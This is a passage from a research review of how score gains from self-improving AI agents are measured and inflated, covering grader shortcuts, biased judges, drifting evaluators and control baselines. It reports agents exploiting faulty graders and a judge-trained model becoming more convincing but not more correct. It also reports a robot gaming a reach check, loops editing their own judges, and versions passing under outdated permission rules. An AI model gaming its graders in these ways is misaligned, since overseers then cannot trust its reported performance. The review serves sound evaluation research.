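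Many of these sentences exploited a fault in the scoring. On SpreadsheetBench, the grader supplied with one method read formula cells without calculating them, so it counted a correct formula as an empty cell. The instruction that worked was to write values instead of formulas. On AIME 2025, a maths competition, the program that read the answers accepted only a bare integer. On LiveMathematicianBench, 85 of 177 questions included the option that another answer is correct but "a stronger result can be proven", and this option was right every time.

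The researchers then fixed the evaluations in which they had found such a shortcut and rescored the same evolved agents. The median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. The table gives accuracy in per cent for five of the cases.

| Benchmark and model | Original agent | Evolved agent | Original plus one sentence | Original, repaired scoring | Evolved, repaired scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, GPT-5.4 nano | 32.0 | 87.3 | 86.7 | 85.8 | 87.7 |
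| SpreadsheetBench, GPT-5.4 nano | 33.5 | 64.6 | 62.5 | 58.0 | 64.7 |
| OfficeQA, GPT-5.6 Luna | 35.5 | 56.6 | 56.9 | 61.0 | 60.9 |
| LiveMathematicianBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 37.0 | 73.8 | 46.7 | 60.8 | 59.6 |
| HotpotQA, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.4 | 71.0 | 67.1 | 78.3 | 85.9 |

On LiveMathematicianBench, one sentence of advice did not make the model choose the suspicious option consistently. The evolved skill contained a longer argument for that option and repeated the advice just before the answer. All of its gain still came from questions that contained the option.

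A few gains survived. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several articles, 5 to 8 points remained because the evolved agents retrieved more of the relevant articles. On HoVer, a fact-checking benchmark where the audit found no shortcut, better search strategies gained 8 to 13 points. On ALFWorld, a simulated household, two methods that rewrite the harness gained 16 to 32 points with the two stronger models. The original agent had kept only the last two steps of its history, and changing that setting gained 29 points in one run. This improvement was real, but it again came from a single change that helped on most tasks at once.

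On SpreadsheetBench, whether a loop found an effect depended on the effect's size. Under the faulty grader, writing values instead of formulas was worth about 30 points, and all eight runs of one method discovered it. Under the repaired grader, it was still worth about 6 points, or two or three tasks on a validation set of 39, because the replacement software could not evaluate some formulas. Only two of the 12 agents evolved with the repaired grader kept writing values.

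In the audit, the researchers chose each sentence after reading the evolved instructions, so they showed that one sentence is enough to produce most of a gain, but not that the rest of the evolved text is useless. Fresh tasks scored by the same faulty grader would not have exposed the shortcuts.

### Held-out checks, larger sets and fresh tasks

The remedy for the winner's curse that takes the fewest extra evaluations is to correct the reported gain without changing the loop. Hu and Tang's loops with 16 items made up to 1,280 candidate evaluations (20 generations of four candidates, each scored on all 16 items). Scoring the first and current instructions on 64 items the loop had not used adds 128 evaluations, a tenth of that maximum. This removed the average bias and cut the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still as large as many of the gains, and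 measuring a gain of a few points would take a few hundred items.

A larger selection set can help the loop choose better candidates as well as report more accurate scores. On TREC, going from 16 to 256 items raised the held-out gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller model and from 14.0 to 20.4 for the larger one. It made no clear difference on GSM8K, where no loop gained more than about 3 points. Each candidate must also be scored on 16 times as many items, which leaves less of a fixed budget for search. On the same budget, GEPA assembled 91 programs with 16 validation items but only nine with 256, and its held-out gains were about the same.

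Drawing fresh tasks for every round prevents the improver from fitting its proposals to one set and stops an old lucky score from blocking later candidates. However, the best of several candidates can still be lucky on the new tasks. Suppose a change lowers the agent's true score by 5 points, and the measured difference has a standard error of 5. The change still has a 16% chance of scoring better than the current version, and when it does, the average measured gain is about 2.6 points. If all proposals are like this, the agent keeps getting worse even though every accepted change appears to be an improvement. Keeping an old lucky score would have slowed that decline by blocking some of these changes. Fresh tasks therefore work best with a selection set large enough to tell good changes from bad ones.

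### REUSE: a promotion rule for a fixed set of tasks

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, designed REUSE, a rule for loops that have to reuse their tasks. It limits the chance of accepting even one false improvement in a whole run.

Standard statistical corrections account for testing many candidates over many rounds, but they assume that nobody designed the candidates in response to earlier results on the same tasks. REUSE limits what the improver learns from those tasks to which candidate, if any, the loop promoted in each round. The improver receives no scores or failures from the evaluation set, though it may use separate development data freely. The evaluation tasks can then influence later proposals only through past promotion decisions, and the rule can account for every possible sequence of those decisions.

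The test compares a candidate with the current version on the tasks where one succeeds and the other fails. If the candidate wins n₊ of M such tasks, the p-value is the probability of at least n₊ heads in M tosses of a fair coin. Suppose each round has K candidates and p promotions have already occurred before round t. There are C(t−1, p) × Kᵖ ways in which that could have happened, where C(t−1, p) counts the possible choices of promotion rounds. For an overall error limit α, REUSE allows each comparison an error probability of

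δ = α / [t(t+1) × (p+1)(p+2) × C(t−1, p) × Kᵖ⁺¹]

These allowances sum to at most α over all rounds, histories and candidates. So with probability at least 1 − α, every promoted change truly improves performance on the kind of task sampled. The guarantee holds only if the evaluation tasks are a random sample that was not used in development.

REUSE requires a great deal of data. With α = 0.05 and eight candidates per round, δ is 1/640 in the first round. If half of this goes to the test and half to estimating the size of the gain, the p-value must be no higher than 1/1,280. Suppose an evaluation set has 100 tasks and the two versions differ on ten of them. A candidate that wins all ten has a p-value of 1/1,024, which is above this limit, so REUSE rejects it.

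The smallest improvement that can be reliably detected also grows during the run. With 2,000 tasks and disagreement on a tenth of them, Sun and colleagues' formula gives about 2.7 points in round 1 and about 6 points by round 100, after three promotions.

They tested the rule on a loop in which a language model modified a program that classifies forest cover from map data. Each run had 200 rounds with up to eight candidates, and 50,000 separate examples served to check every promotion. These are the results of 30 runs per rule with 2,000 evaluation examples:

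| Promotion rule | Promotions per run | False promotions in all runs | True gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| 5% significance test for each candidate | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 |
| 5% error limit split evenly over all 1,600 comparisons | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

Under the simple rule, about 19% of promotions were false, yet the final program was as good as the one from REUSE. REUSE's benefit was a short list of changes that all held up. That matters to someone who claims that improvements accumulated or wants to reuse one of the changes elsewhere, but much less to someone who only wants the final program. With 10,000 examples, even the evenly split limit gained nearly as much as REUSE (6.90 points compared with 7.19).

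These results are compatible with Hu and Tang's, because a strict test loses little of the gain when a loop can score each candidate on thousands of examples, but most of it when there are only 16. Classifying map data is quick, while an agent may need many minutes for one coding task, and Sun and colleagues have not yet tested REUSE on such agents. In the census, only 17 of the 90 studies used a promotion rule that allows for noise, counting those that only repeated each evaluation.

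### Choosing changes without task scores

A loop can also avoid the winner's curse by not using scores to choose between candidates. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong et al., 2026) describes such a loop, called ELITE. In each generation, the agent examines its own source code for limitations and proposes several improvements. It implements each one separately, starting from the same parent. A model then reads the resulting programs, judges which new mechanisms fit together and which overlap or conflict, and writes a compatible selection into one new agent. Automatic checks test whether this agent runs and can call its tools. If it fails, the loop keeps the parent. No candidate attempts a benchmark task during this process.

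On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, ELITE raised the agent's success rate from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% on the same tasks, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well its descendants perform, reached 88.3%. ELITE took about a ninth of the Darwin Gödel Machine's time and a third of the Huxley-Gödel Machine's. With 60 tasks, a score near 86% has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so the differences between the three methods are too small to rank them. ELITE's gain of 25.6 points over the starting agent is much too large to be noise of this kind. It also cannot come from picking lucky candidates, because ELITE's loop had no scores to pick from.

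Performance collapsed when Ren and colleagues removed the automatic checks, but those checks detect only broken programs. ELITE doesn't measure whether a change that runs correctly makes the agent worse at its work, and relies on the model's reading of the code to catch this. A user would still need to test the finished agent, and if they tested several versions and kept the best, the winner's curse would again inflate the best score.

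## When the grader shares the agent's errors or changes during the run

Testing an agent on new tasks reveals whether its score was lucky, but not whether the grader is faulty, like the one that counted spreadsheet formulas as empty cells. Switching to another grader helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first.

### How a shared bias enters an audit

Chen and colleagues use a small model of this. Let u(s) be the true score of agent s, meaning the average score a perfect grader would give it. The judge that guides the loop gives u(s) + b(s), plus noise. The judge's bias, b(s), is the amount by which it systematically overrates that agent's work, for instance because it favours long or plausible answers. The audit grader gives u(s) + λb(s), plus its own noise, where λ is the share of the judge's bias that the audit grader also has. λ is 1 for the same judge used in the same way,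 and 0 for a grader whose errors are unrelated to the judge's.

If the audit's noise averages to zero for every agent that the loop could select, then

expected audited gain − expected true gain = λ × (expected bias for the final agent − bias for the first)

A judge's bias distorts the measured gain only if the bias changes between versions. A judge that overrates every version by 10 points still measures the gain correctly. But a self-improvement loop keeps the changes its judge scores higher, and a change can raise the score by increasing either the agent's true quality, u, or the judge's bias, b.

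Suppose a loop accepts five changes and each raises the judge's bias b by 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1, for a total increase of 0.10. With λ = 0.5, the audit overstates the true gain by 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05. If the judge had no bias at the start and the agent's true success rate stayed at 0.50, the audit's success rate would average 0.55. Adding more audit tasks would make this estimate more precise but would not remove the 0.05 error.

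The result assumes that both graders' scores are on a common scale and that one λ holds for all versions of the agent. Real graders may not meet these assumptions, and λ can be negative, in which case a rising bias makes the audit understate the gain.

### A judge that accepted more and more wrong answers

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured a rise in bias of this kind in small language models that trained on their own verdicts. In each of two rounds, Qwen3-4B answered 128 school maths problems four times each and judged every answer without seeing the correct one. It was then trained with direct preference optimisation to favour the kind of answer it had accepted over the kind it had rejected. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's step-by-step reasoning. For the audit, a program checked the model's final answers to 1,319 separate problems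 against the correct ones, and the results were not used in training.

Over three training runs, the judge's average pass rate rose from 72% to 94%. Accuracy was 21% before and 20% after.

The judge was the model in training, so it might have become more lenient. To rule this out, Zhou used a frozen copy of the original judge to grade answers to 128 of the test problems. This copy accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after training, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. In a control experiment that rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, the gap between pass rate and accuracy hardly changed, and accuracy rose by about 3 points.

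Judges that took no part in training also accepted more of the wrong answers. The table gives results from one of the three runs. Its last column shows each judge's rise divided by the training judge's rise, which is a rough λ for wrong answers (Zhou does not calculate one).

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | After | Rough λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the training judge | 65.1% | 90.6% | 1 |
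| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 0.77 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama, all must accept | 43.8% | 55.2% | 0.45 |

Judges from other developers shared less of the bias than the larger Qwen models did, but still a good deal of it. The panel accepted the fewest wrong answers, but the rate at which it accepted them rose more than it did for Llama judging alone.

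How a judge is used can matter more than which model it is. The Qwen3-4B judge accepted 72% of the wrong answers when Zhou told it to recompute the answer and reject it if unsure, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing, even with the candidate answer visible throughout. This works only if the judge can solve the problem, and Qwen3-4B could solve 93% of these problems with its reasoning switched on. On programming problems, writing an answer first made an 8-billion-parameter judge more reliable but a 1.7-billion-parameter judge less reliable, because most of the smaller model's own solutions were wrong.

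Suppressing step-by-step reasoning accounts for much of the effect's size in the main experiment. The gap between pass rate and accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, because a pass rate cannot exceed 100%. When Qwen models could reason step by step and began with an accuracy of 76% to 88%, the gap after training was only 9 to 13 points. With Gemma-3-12B as both model and judge, three of five runs showed the inflation.

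Selection alone can produce the same gap. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 problems and then judge them. When Zhou took the program the model judged best out of the 16, instead of a single program, the gap between the model's verdicts and the unit test results widened from 20 to 59 points. The share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%. Many self-evolving agents choose between candidate changes in a similar way.

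### A robot that passed its tests but never finished the task

*What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) describes a loop in which coding agents wrote and revised the skills of a simulated kitchen robot for 123 rounds. The target task was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge, which takes about 15 steps. An evaluator with access to the physics simulator's internal state judged each step. In the standard procedure, a new skill first had to fix a recorded failure when that failure was replayed in the simulator. It was then compared with the old skill in fresh scenes and on a held-out task. People could repair the testing system but could not write skills.

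The loop kept accepting changes, but the robot never completed the fridge task. In each of the last twenty or so rounds, it failed at finding the top shelf in the same three of the four scenes and at grasping in the fourth.

Part of the trouble was that the evaluator's physical checks were inaccurate. For much of the run, it counted any target within a sphere around the base of the robot's arm as reachable. The robot learned to park so that the target was right at the surface of that sphere, and in hundreds of recorded successes the target is within a millimetre of it. The arm couldn't reach the object from there. Early in the run, the evaluator also accepted a point on the front lip of the lower shelf as the top shelf.

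But a test can also be right about one step and say little about the task. A better grasping skill, accepted in round 118, won repeated comparisons on unseen scenes, including one on the held-out task. Five rounds without a single task success followed. Wang explains this with a product:

change in task success = P(reaching the step) × change in the step's success rate × P(finishing after it)

If the robot reaches the grasp in 5% of attempts and finishes the task after 10% of successful grasps, a 20-percentage-point improvement in grasp success adds only 0.1 percentage points to task success.

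Weak tests also contributed. When the old skill already passed everything in the fresh scenes, the rules required no improvement there, and the loop accepted about two dozen changes based on replayed failures that the coding agent had already seen. Wang's study is therefore a less clear example of shared bias than Zhou's. It cannot show how much each problem contributed, because it is a single run in which both the coding model and the tests changed.

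Checking whether the whole task succeeded could also mislead. The robot sometimes completed the simpler task of putting an object in the sink, but mostly because the gripper opened in the wrong place and the object happened to fall in. An audit that counted these successes would have credited the robot with a skill it didn't have.

### When the loop edits its own judge

People made 113 repairs to Wang's testing system, about twice the number of changes the loop accepted. Partway through the run, repairs to the evaluator changed what counted as success. In the census by Chen and colleagues, 14 of the 90 studies describe a system that alters its own evaluator, scoring rubric or tests, and eight of those 14 report no fixed outside reference to govern the changes.

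Chen and colleagues call the resulting problem criterion drift, in which a curve can rise merely because the judge changed. For example, an agent might get half of its answers right in every round, with a judge that accepts all correct answers. If the judge also accepts 10% of wrong answers in round 1 and 30% in round 5, the score rises from 55% to 65% even though the agent hasn't changed. A judge that becomes stricter can also hide a real improvement.

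Saved outputs make it possible to separate the two effects. Write J₁(A₁) for the score that the first judge gives the first agent, and so on. Then

J₅(A₅) − J₁(A₁) = [J₅(A₅) − J₅(A₁)] + [J₅(A₁) − J₁(A₁)]

The first bracket compares the two agents under one judge, and the second compares the two judges on one agent's work. In the example, the first is zero and the second is 10 points. Using only the first bracket removes the drift, but the comparison still includes any bias the later judge has towards the later agent.

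A system can test every new judge against the same fixed external reference, such as a set of outputs with trusted labels, before that judge takes over. Chen and colleagues report that the Red Queen Gödel Machine, a system in which agents and evaluators evolve together, does this. The shared test makes the judges comparable with one another, but it doesn't make their scores on new work comparable. Two judges that each match 90% of the labels may disagree widely about an essay that neither has seen.

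The system also scored its agents with panels that included its own evolved grader. Its proof-writing agent appeared to beat a human-engineered baseline when that grader was on the panel, but the two were about level without it, at 4.03 for the agent and 4.08 for the baseline. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting panel scores with and without the evolved grader.

A set of labelled answers can also become unrepresentative as the agent changes. The error rate of Zhou's frozen judge on the model's current wrong answers rose from 65% to 89% during training. The rise would not have shown up on a fixed set of early labelled answers, because the judge's score on that set would have stayed the same. A reference set therefore needs newly labelled outputs from later checkpoints, as well as a fixed part for comparing judges.

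### Outdated scores in an archive

Loops that build on an archive of earlier versions face a similar difficulty, because each stored score reflects the rules in force when the loop measured it. Shah and Kathrotia, citing the 2026 preprint *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, warn that when operators tighten safety or permission rules, old scores can keep unsafe versions in use unless the loop tests those versions again.

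For example, a version might have scored 70% by downloading files that the rules now forbid, while newer versions, tested under the new rules, score 60%. A loop that favours high scores will keep choosing the old version as a parent, and its descendants may also download forbidden files.

If only the grader has changed, regrading saved outputs is enough. If the rules about what the agent may do have changed, the old versions have to attempt the tasks again, because their saved outputs were produced under the old rules. Retesting 80 versions on 60 tasks would take 4,800 attempts. A loop could make fewer attempts by retesting a version only when it is about to become a parent. This would catch scores that are now too high, but it could overlook a version whose old score is now too low.

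Stored conclusions go out of date too. One of the coding agents in Wang's run argued from its history that a repaired model was unavailable, although the current records showed the model working. Wang recommends marking conclusions as expired when their evaluator changes. Wang also recommends replaying the archive under a new evaluator before adopting it, to see which past decisions it would reverse. Wang did not test either recommendation.

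### Estimating λ, and why open-ended tasks make it hard

To estimate λ, an evaluator needs a third grader, the reference, whose errors are unrelated to the judge's bias. Chen and colleagues suggest a program that checks the claimed property directly, a panel of experts with measured agreement, or a fixed set of labelled outputs. The judge, the audit grader and the reference all score the same outputs from an early and a late checkpoint. Suppose the gain is 0.25 according to the judge's scores, 0.17 according to the audit grader's and 0.05 according to the reference's. The judge's excess over the reference is 0.20 and the audit grader's is 0.12, so λ is about 0.12/0.20 = 0.6.

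An evaluator who can apply the reference to every output should use it as the audit. When that is too expensive, estimating λ from a sample is useful, but a small sample gives only a rough estimate. If the judge and the reference disagree on a fifth of outputs, labelling 200 outputs from each checkpoint measures the rise in bias with a standard error of about 0.04. That is large compared with the rise of 0.10 in the example with five changes.

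Maths and code often have a reference to grade against. In the census, 57 of the 65 studies in verifiable domains audit only with executable checks, simulators or reference answers. The census's other 25 studies include open-ended work, such as writing, which may have no single correct result. Of these 25, one uses only human raters, four use only a model judge, 15 use a mixture of graders, and five report no audit beyond the development tasks.

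Experts may disagree about an essay or a research plan, and they may share the judge's weakness for a confident style. Zhou cites earlier research in which people, like the models that imitate their preferences, sometimes chose a convincing answer over a correct one. If the reference inherits a share ρ of the judge's bias, the procedure above no longer recovers λ. It gives

estimated λ = (λ − ρ) / (1 − ρ)

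If the true λ is 0.5 and ρ is 0.3, the estimated λ is 0.29. If ρ is also 0.5, the experts and the audit grader overstate the gain by the same amount, so the estimate is zero and the audit appears to show no problem.

Programs can check parts of some open-ended work, and these checks can at least reveal a discrepancy with a grader's scores. Chen and colleagues describe MASS, in which one model serves as agent, evaluator and optimiser. One of the two external judges had also generated MASS's synthetic tasks. The judges' scores showed gains, but results on two benchmarks with executable tests stayed flat. This discrepancy means that the judges' scores need support from a more independent grader. It does not prove that the gains were false, because the two benchmarks may not measure what the judges were rewarding.

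## Whether the gain comes from what the agent learned

Suppose an agent scores 40% on held-out tasks before it evolves and 52% afterwards, and the grader is reliable. The 12-point rise may still have little to do with the lessons the agent stored. Either run may have been lucky or unlucky. The agent now reads a longer prompt, which can change its behaviour whatever the added text contains. It may also be using more computation. Or its notes may hold only generic advice that any set of tasks could have taught, such as checking work before submitting it.

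Researchers test these explanations by running control versions of the experiment.

| Control | How it works | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| No-update baseline | The same agent attempts the same tasks with its lasting changes switched off throughout | Random variation between runs, and changes in a hosted model |
| Unrelated experience | The agent learns from the same amount of practice on tasks irrelevant to the test | Longer context, generic advice and familiarity with the tools |
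| Shuffled experience | The agent learns from the relevant tasks in a different order | Whether the order of the tasks matters |
| Equal-budget search | An unchanged agent spends the same number of attempts, with the same feedback, on retrying the tasks | Extra computation and repeated tries |

In the example, suppose the unchanged agent scores 43% when retested, and an agent with unrelated experience scores 47%. Then 3 of the 12 points come from chance or outside changes, 4 from the general effects of having any experience, and 5 from relevant experience. Each difference has its own random error, so the evaluator has to run every condition several times.

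### How far an unchanged agent's score moves

*Trace Evolution Bench* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around the no-update baseline. Its main part has 140 coding tasks adapted from one software project, with 80 for learning, 20 for validation and 40 for testing. In each of three rounds, the agent attempts some of the learning tasks and proposes one update to its written instructions or notes. The loop keeps the update if the validation score does not fall. The agent attempts the 40 test tasks before the first round and after every round, and hidden unit tests determine whether it succeeds.

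The unchanged agent takes the same four tests. The difference between its highest and lowest scores is the noise band. The benchmark then calculates

excess = (evolving agent's last score − its first) − (unchanged agent's last score − its first)

and credits the update method only if the excess is larger than the band. Both agents should be identical at the first test, so the researchers set aside any comparison in which their first scores differ by 10 points or more.

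The experiments used three methods, each simplified from a published one. GEPA rewrites the agent's instructions, ACE builds up a playbook, and ExpeL collects insights from successes and failures. The table shows three runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each run used a different random seed to set the order of the learning tasks.

| Run | Unchanged agent's four scores (%) | Noise band | GEPA excess | ACE excess | ExpeL excess |
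|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5, 67.5, 65.0, 60.0 | 7.5 | +15.0 | +20.0 | +15.0 |
| 2 | 62.5, 65.0, 62.5, 60.0 | 5.0 | +15.0 | +10.0 | +7.5 |
| 3 | 62.5, 62.5, 65.0, 52.5 | 12.5 | −12.5 | +10.0 | +20.0 |

Seven of the nine results are above their bands. With two other models, GLM and MiniMax, only three of 18 results are above their bands, and three more are unusable because the starting scores differed too much. In one of those three, the evolving agent began at 5% and the unchanged one at 72.5%. No method beat its band in every run with all three models. The benchmark also has office and manufacturing tasks, on which no method beat its band with DeepSeek. On the office tasks, the unchanged agent's score moved by as much as 17.5 points.

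### Why the noise band is a rough test

The DeepSeek results depend heavily on the baseline. In run 1, the unchanged agent's score fell by 7.5 points, the full width of its band, so any method with a positive gain passed. In the other two runs, a method had to gain more than 2.5 points, or one task, to pass. Across the nine results, the average excess is 11.1 points, of which 4.4 came from the evolving agents' gains and 6.7 from the unchanged agents' losses.

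Subtracting the unchanged agent's loss is correct if the hosted model got worse for every agent during the experiment, but it overstates the methods' gains if the unchanged agent scored low by chance in its last test. The three methods also share one unchanged agent per run, so the nine results are not independent.

Beating the band does not establish that a gain is statistically significant. If the noise is normally distributed and independent between tests, an update that does nothing will still beat its band roughly one time in six. More tests can also widen the band but never narrow it. On the office tasks, two extra tests of one unchanged agent widened its band from 7.5 to 12.5 points. A standard deviation would be a better measure because it does not grow systematically with the number of tests.

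Judging each run separately can also hide a pattern. ExpeL has eight usable results on the coding tasks across the three models, each with its own baseline. Its excess is positive in all eight and averages 12.5 points. If its updates had no effect, the probability of eight positive results would be 1 in 256. This pattern was noticed after the fact, in only one of three methods, so it needs a fresh test. On the office tasks, ExpeL's average excess with DeepSeek was only 4.2 points. Still, the failure to reproduce the DeepSeek result looks less complete for ExpeL than the band rule suggests.

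Even a large, repeatable excess would rule out only the first explanation, chance. Every failure on the coding tasks happened because the agent ran out of its 12 allowed steps, so a generic reminder to finish sooner might help as much as any lesson about fixing bugs. Telling the two apart requires a comparison with an agent that has unrelated experience.

### Related, unrelated and shuffled experience in Minecraft

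*MC-EvoBench* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran that control in Minecraft, where an agent that has already made a pickaxe will mine stone faster without having learned anything. It therefore reset the world and the inventory between practice and test, and let only the agent's memory carry over.

The tested agent has a language model that plans short subgoals and a separate controller that carries them out. After each stage of practice, the agent saves a written record. When planning, it retrieves up to four records, favouring those whose instructions share words with the current instruction. During the test, it can read its memory but not add to it.

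The benchmark has three pairs of practice and test tasks. The agent practises making birch planks before being tested on acacia planks, a wooden axe before a wooden shovel, and a stone pickaxe before a stone shovel. Agents with unrelated experience practise collecting other materials for the same number of game steps. Agents with shuffled experience get the related tasks in reverse order. The table gives the share of the test's stages that the agent completed, averaged over five seeds.

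| Test | No experience | Related | Unrelated | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acacia planks (2 stages) | 40% | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| Wooden shovel (5 stages) | 32% | 20% | 16% | 24% |
| Stone shovel (8 stages) | 15% | 5% | 2.5% | 7.5% |

On both tool tests, agents with related experience did worse than agents with none, by 12 and 10 points. The controls, unrelated and shuffled experience, also lowered the scores, so relevant lessons were probably not the cause. Having any memory may have disrupted the planning. If so, comparing related experience only with no experience would hide whatever the relevant lessons contributed. Agents with related experience scored higher than those with unrelated experience on all three tests, but by only 4 and 2.5 points on the tool tests.

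Song and colleagues combine the controls in an adjusted contrast:

adjusted contrast = related − ½ × (unrelated + shuffled)

It is 5 points for acacia planks and zero for both tools. All three 95% intervals include zero, as do those for the study's two other progress measures. Without one seed, the 5-point result would be −19.

The formula can understate what the agent learned, because shuffled experience also comes from the relevant tasks. Suppose related and shuffled experience each raise the score by 20 points and unrelated experience has no effect. The agent gained 20 points from the relevant tasks, regardless of their order, but the adjusted contrast is only 10. Reporting the two differences separately would avoid this problem.

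Reversing the order also meant that the agent attempted the later steps before it had the materials for them, and every practice attempt in this condition timed out. The resulting memory recorded failed attempts, yet it helped at least as much as the memory from related practice. Related practice had not gone well either, since the agent completed only 8% to 15% of its stages. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about an agent that has succeeded at something and has a useful method to remember.

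Although the conditions were equal in game steps, agents with related experience made about 25 calls to the planning model during practice before the stone shovel test, compared with about 16 in the two control conditions. The extra calls should have favoured related experience, so they do not explain the missing gain. The planner may also have received different amounts of memory text, because unrelated records share fewer words with the test instructions.

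### How many seeds a null result needs

The agent may still have learned something when the interval includes zero, and the upper end of the interval indicates how large the gain could plausibly be. For the stone shovel, the interval for the adjusted contrast runs from −9.5 to +9.5 points, so a benefit of more than 10 points is unlikely. For acacia planks, it runs from −72 to +82 points, which rules out very little.

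The published scores for each seed make it possible to estimate an adequate sample, using a version of Zeng and colleagues' formula for runs paired by seed. If s is the standard deviation of a contrast across seeds, the same 80% chance of detecting a true effect of Δ points takes about this many seeds:

N = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s / Δ)²

| Test | s for the adjusted contrast (points) | Seeds to detect 10 points | Seeds to detect 5 points | Seeds to detect 10 points, related against no experience |
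|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acacia planks | 62 | 304 | 1,215 | 490 |
| Wooden shovel | 12 | 12 | 47 | 41 |
| Stone shovel | 8 | 5 | 18 | 9 |

The smallest numbers should be two or three higher, because the formula treats s as known. But s is estimated from five seeds, so the true requirement could be anywhere from a third of the number shown to eight times as many. A sensible plan for the tool tests would be to run a pilot of about 20 seeds and then recalculate.

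The acacia test needs hundreds of seeds mainly because it has only two stages, so each run scores 0%, 50% or 100%. Using several test tasks per seed would take less compute than running 300 seeds. More seeds would not make the result more general, because all the runs take place in the same Minecraft world.

A low score also limits what a test can detect. In the stone shovel test, the agent without experience completed on average just over one of the eight stages. Only the last stage differs from practice, so the agent would hardly ever have had a chance to apply a lesson about it. The narrow interval for this test partly reflects scores that were too low to fall and seldom rose.

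The same formula applies to Trace Evolution Bench. On its coding tasks, the scores of unchanged DeepSeek agents had a standard deviation of about 4 points. The excess combines four such scores, so its standard deviation is about 8 points, and detecting a 5-point effect takes about 20 runs per method. Testing every version five times would reduce this to four runs if every run produced equally useful lessons, but runs differ in what the agent learns, so the real number is higher.

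### Spending the same budget on retries

Loops that improve an agent's harness often try each task many times, and repeated attempts can raise a score without any learning. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave each method five attempts per task on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Two methods left the harness unchanged. One made five independent attempts, and the other revised its previous attempt each time. The remaining two methods changed the harness after each attempt. One used a single harness for all tasks, and the other used a separate harness for each task. The table shows averages over three models.

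| Method | Solved without access to tests (%) | Solved in at least one of five attempts, with tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Five successive revisions | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| One evolving harness for all tasks | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| An evolving harness for each task | 71.8 | 85.6 |

With one attempt per task, the original harness solved about 68% of tasks and the evolved shared harness solved 69.7%, a gain of about 2 points. Evolving the harness appears to gain 11 points over the original's single attempt if the evaluator counts the best of five attempts, but plain retries gained more.

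This control can be too strict for a harness that people will reuse. Five attempts at each of 1,000 new tasks take 5,000 attempts, while an evolved harness would need 1,000, plus the 445 used to evolve it. Retries also help most when a test can pick out the successful attempt, and users often have no such test. But the saving matters only if the harness works on new tasks. Wang and colleagues evolved the shared harness on 45 tasks, chose the best version on ten others and tested it on the remaining 34. The average was 63.2% both before and after evolution. Each of the 34 tasks counts for 2.9 points in a single run, so the experiment could easily have missed a gain of a few points.

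*Self-Harness* (2026) reports the opposite result. Its final harnesses improved scores on held-out tasks for all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks, one of which was an earlier version of Terminal-Bench. Its loop has a gate meant to block edits that help on one set of tasks but hurt performance on the other. If the held-out tasks influence which edits survive, they are not a fully independent test. But selection alone is unlikely to explain the largest gain, from 44.4% to 85.0% on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app tasks. The two studies used different loops, so the failure on Terminal-Bench 2.1 may be a problem with one method rather than with harness evolution in general.

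In Wang and colleagues' tests on long games, evolving a harness for each task also beat retries. One benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, uses visual games with unstated rules and scores the agent's efficiency against a human's. Within 2,000 actions, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed harness and 77.5 when it could also write itself notes, skills and tools. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 21.1 to 38.2. When only the notes evolved, Opus scored 59.3 and Terra 25.9, so much of the gain came from the skills and tools, such as a program that compares successive screens. On five games from another benchmark, EdgeBench, the average gains were smaller, at 6.4 points for Opus and 3.9 for Terra.

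Extra attempts do not explain these gains, because both versions had the same budget. However, the agent adapted its harness to the same game it was scored on, and the score was the best from the whole run. The experiment shows useful learning within a game, but not that the agent would play the next game better.

### Writing a lesson and using it

A stored lesson can help only if someone writes a good one and the agent then follows it. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, separated the two by having different models do each job. Seven models took turns as the improver and six as the agent. There were three benchmarks, covering software repair (SWE-bench Verified), tool use (MCP-Atlas) and work with written skills (SkillsBench). For agent f and improver e,

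gain(f, e) = score of f with the harness that e has updated − score of f with the original harness

An improver's rating is its average gain over three fixed agents. An agent's rating is its largest gain with any of three fixed improvers.

The choice of improver made little difference. The best and worst improvers were at most 3.1 points apart on any benchmark, and the ranking changed across benchmarks. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, produced the largest gain on SkillsBench (3.8 points, compared with 2.3 for Claude Opus 4.6).

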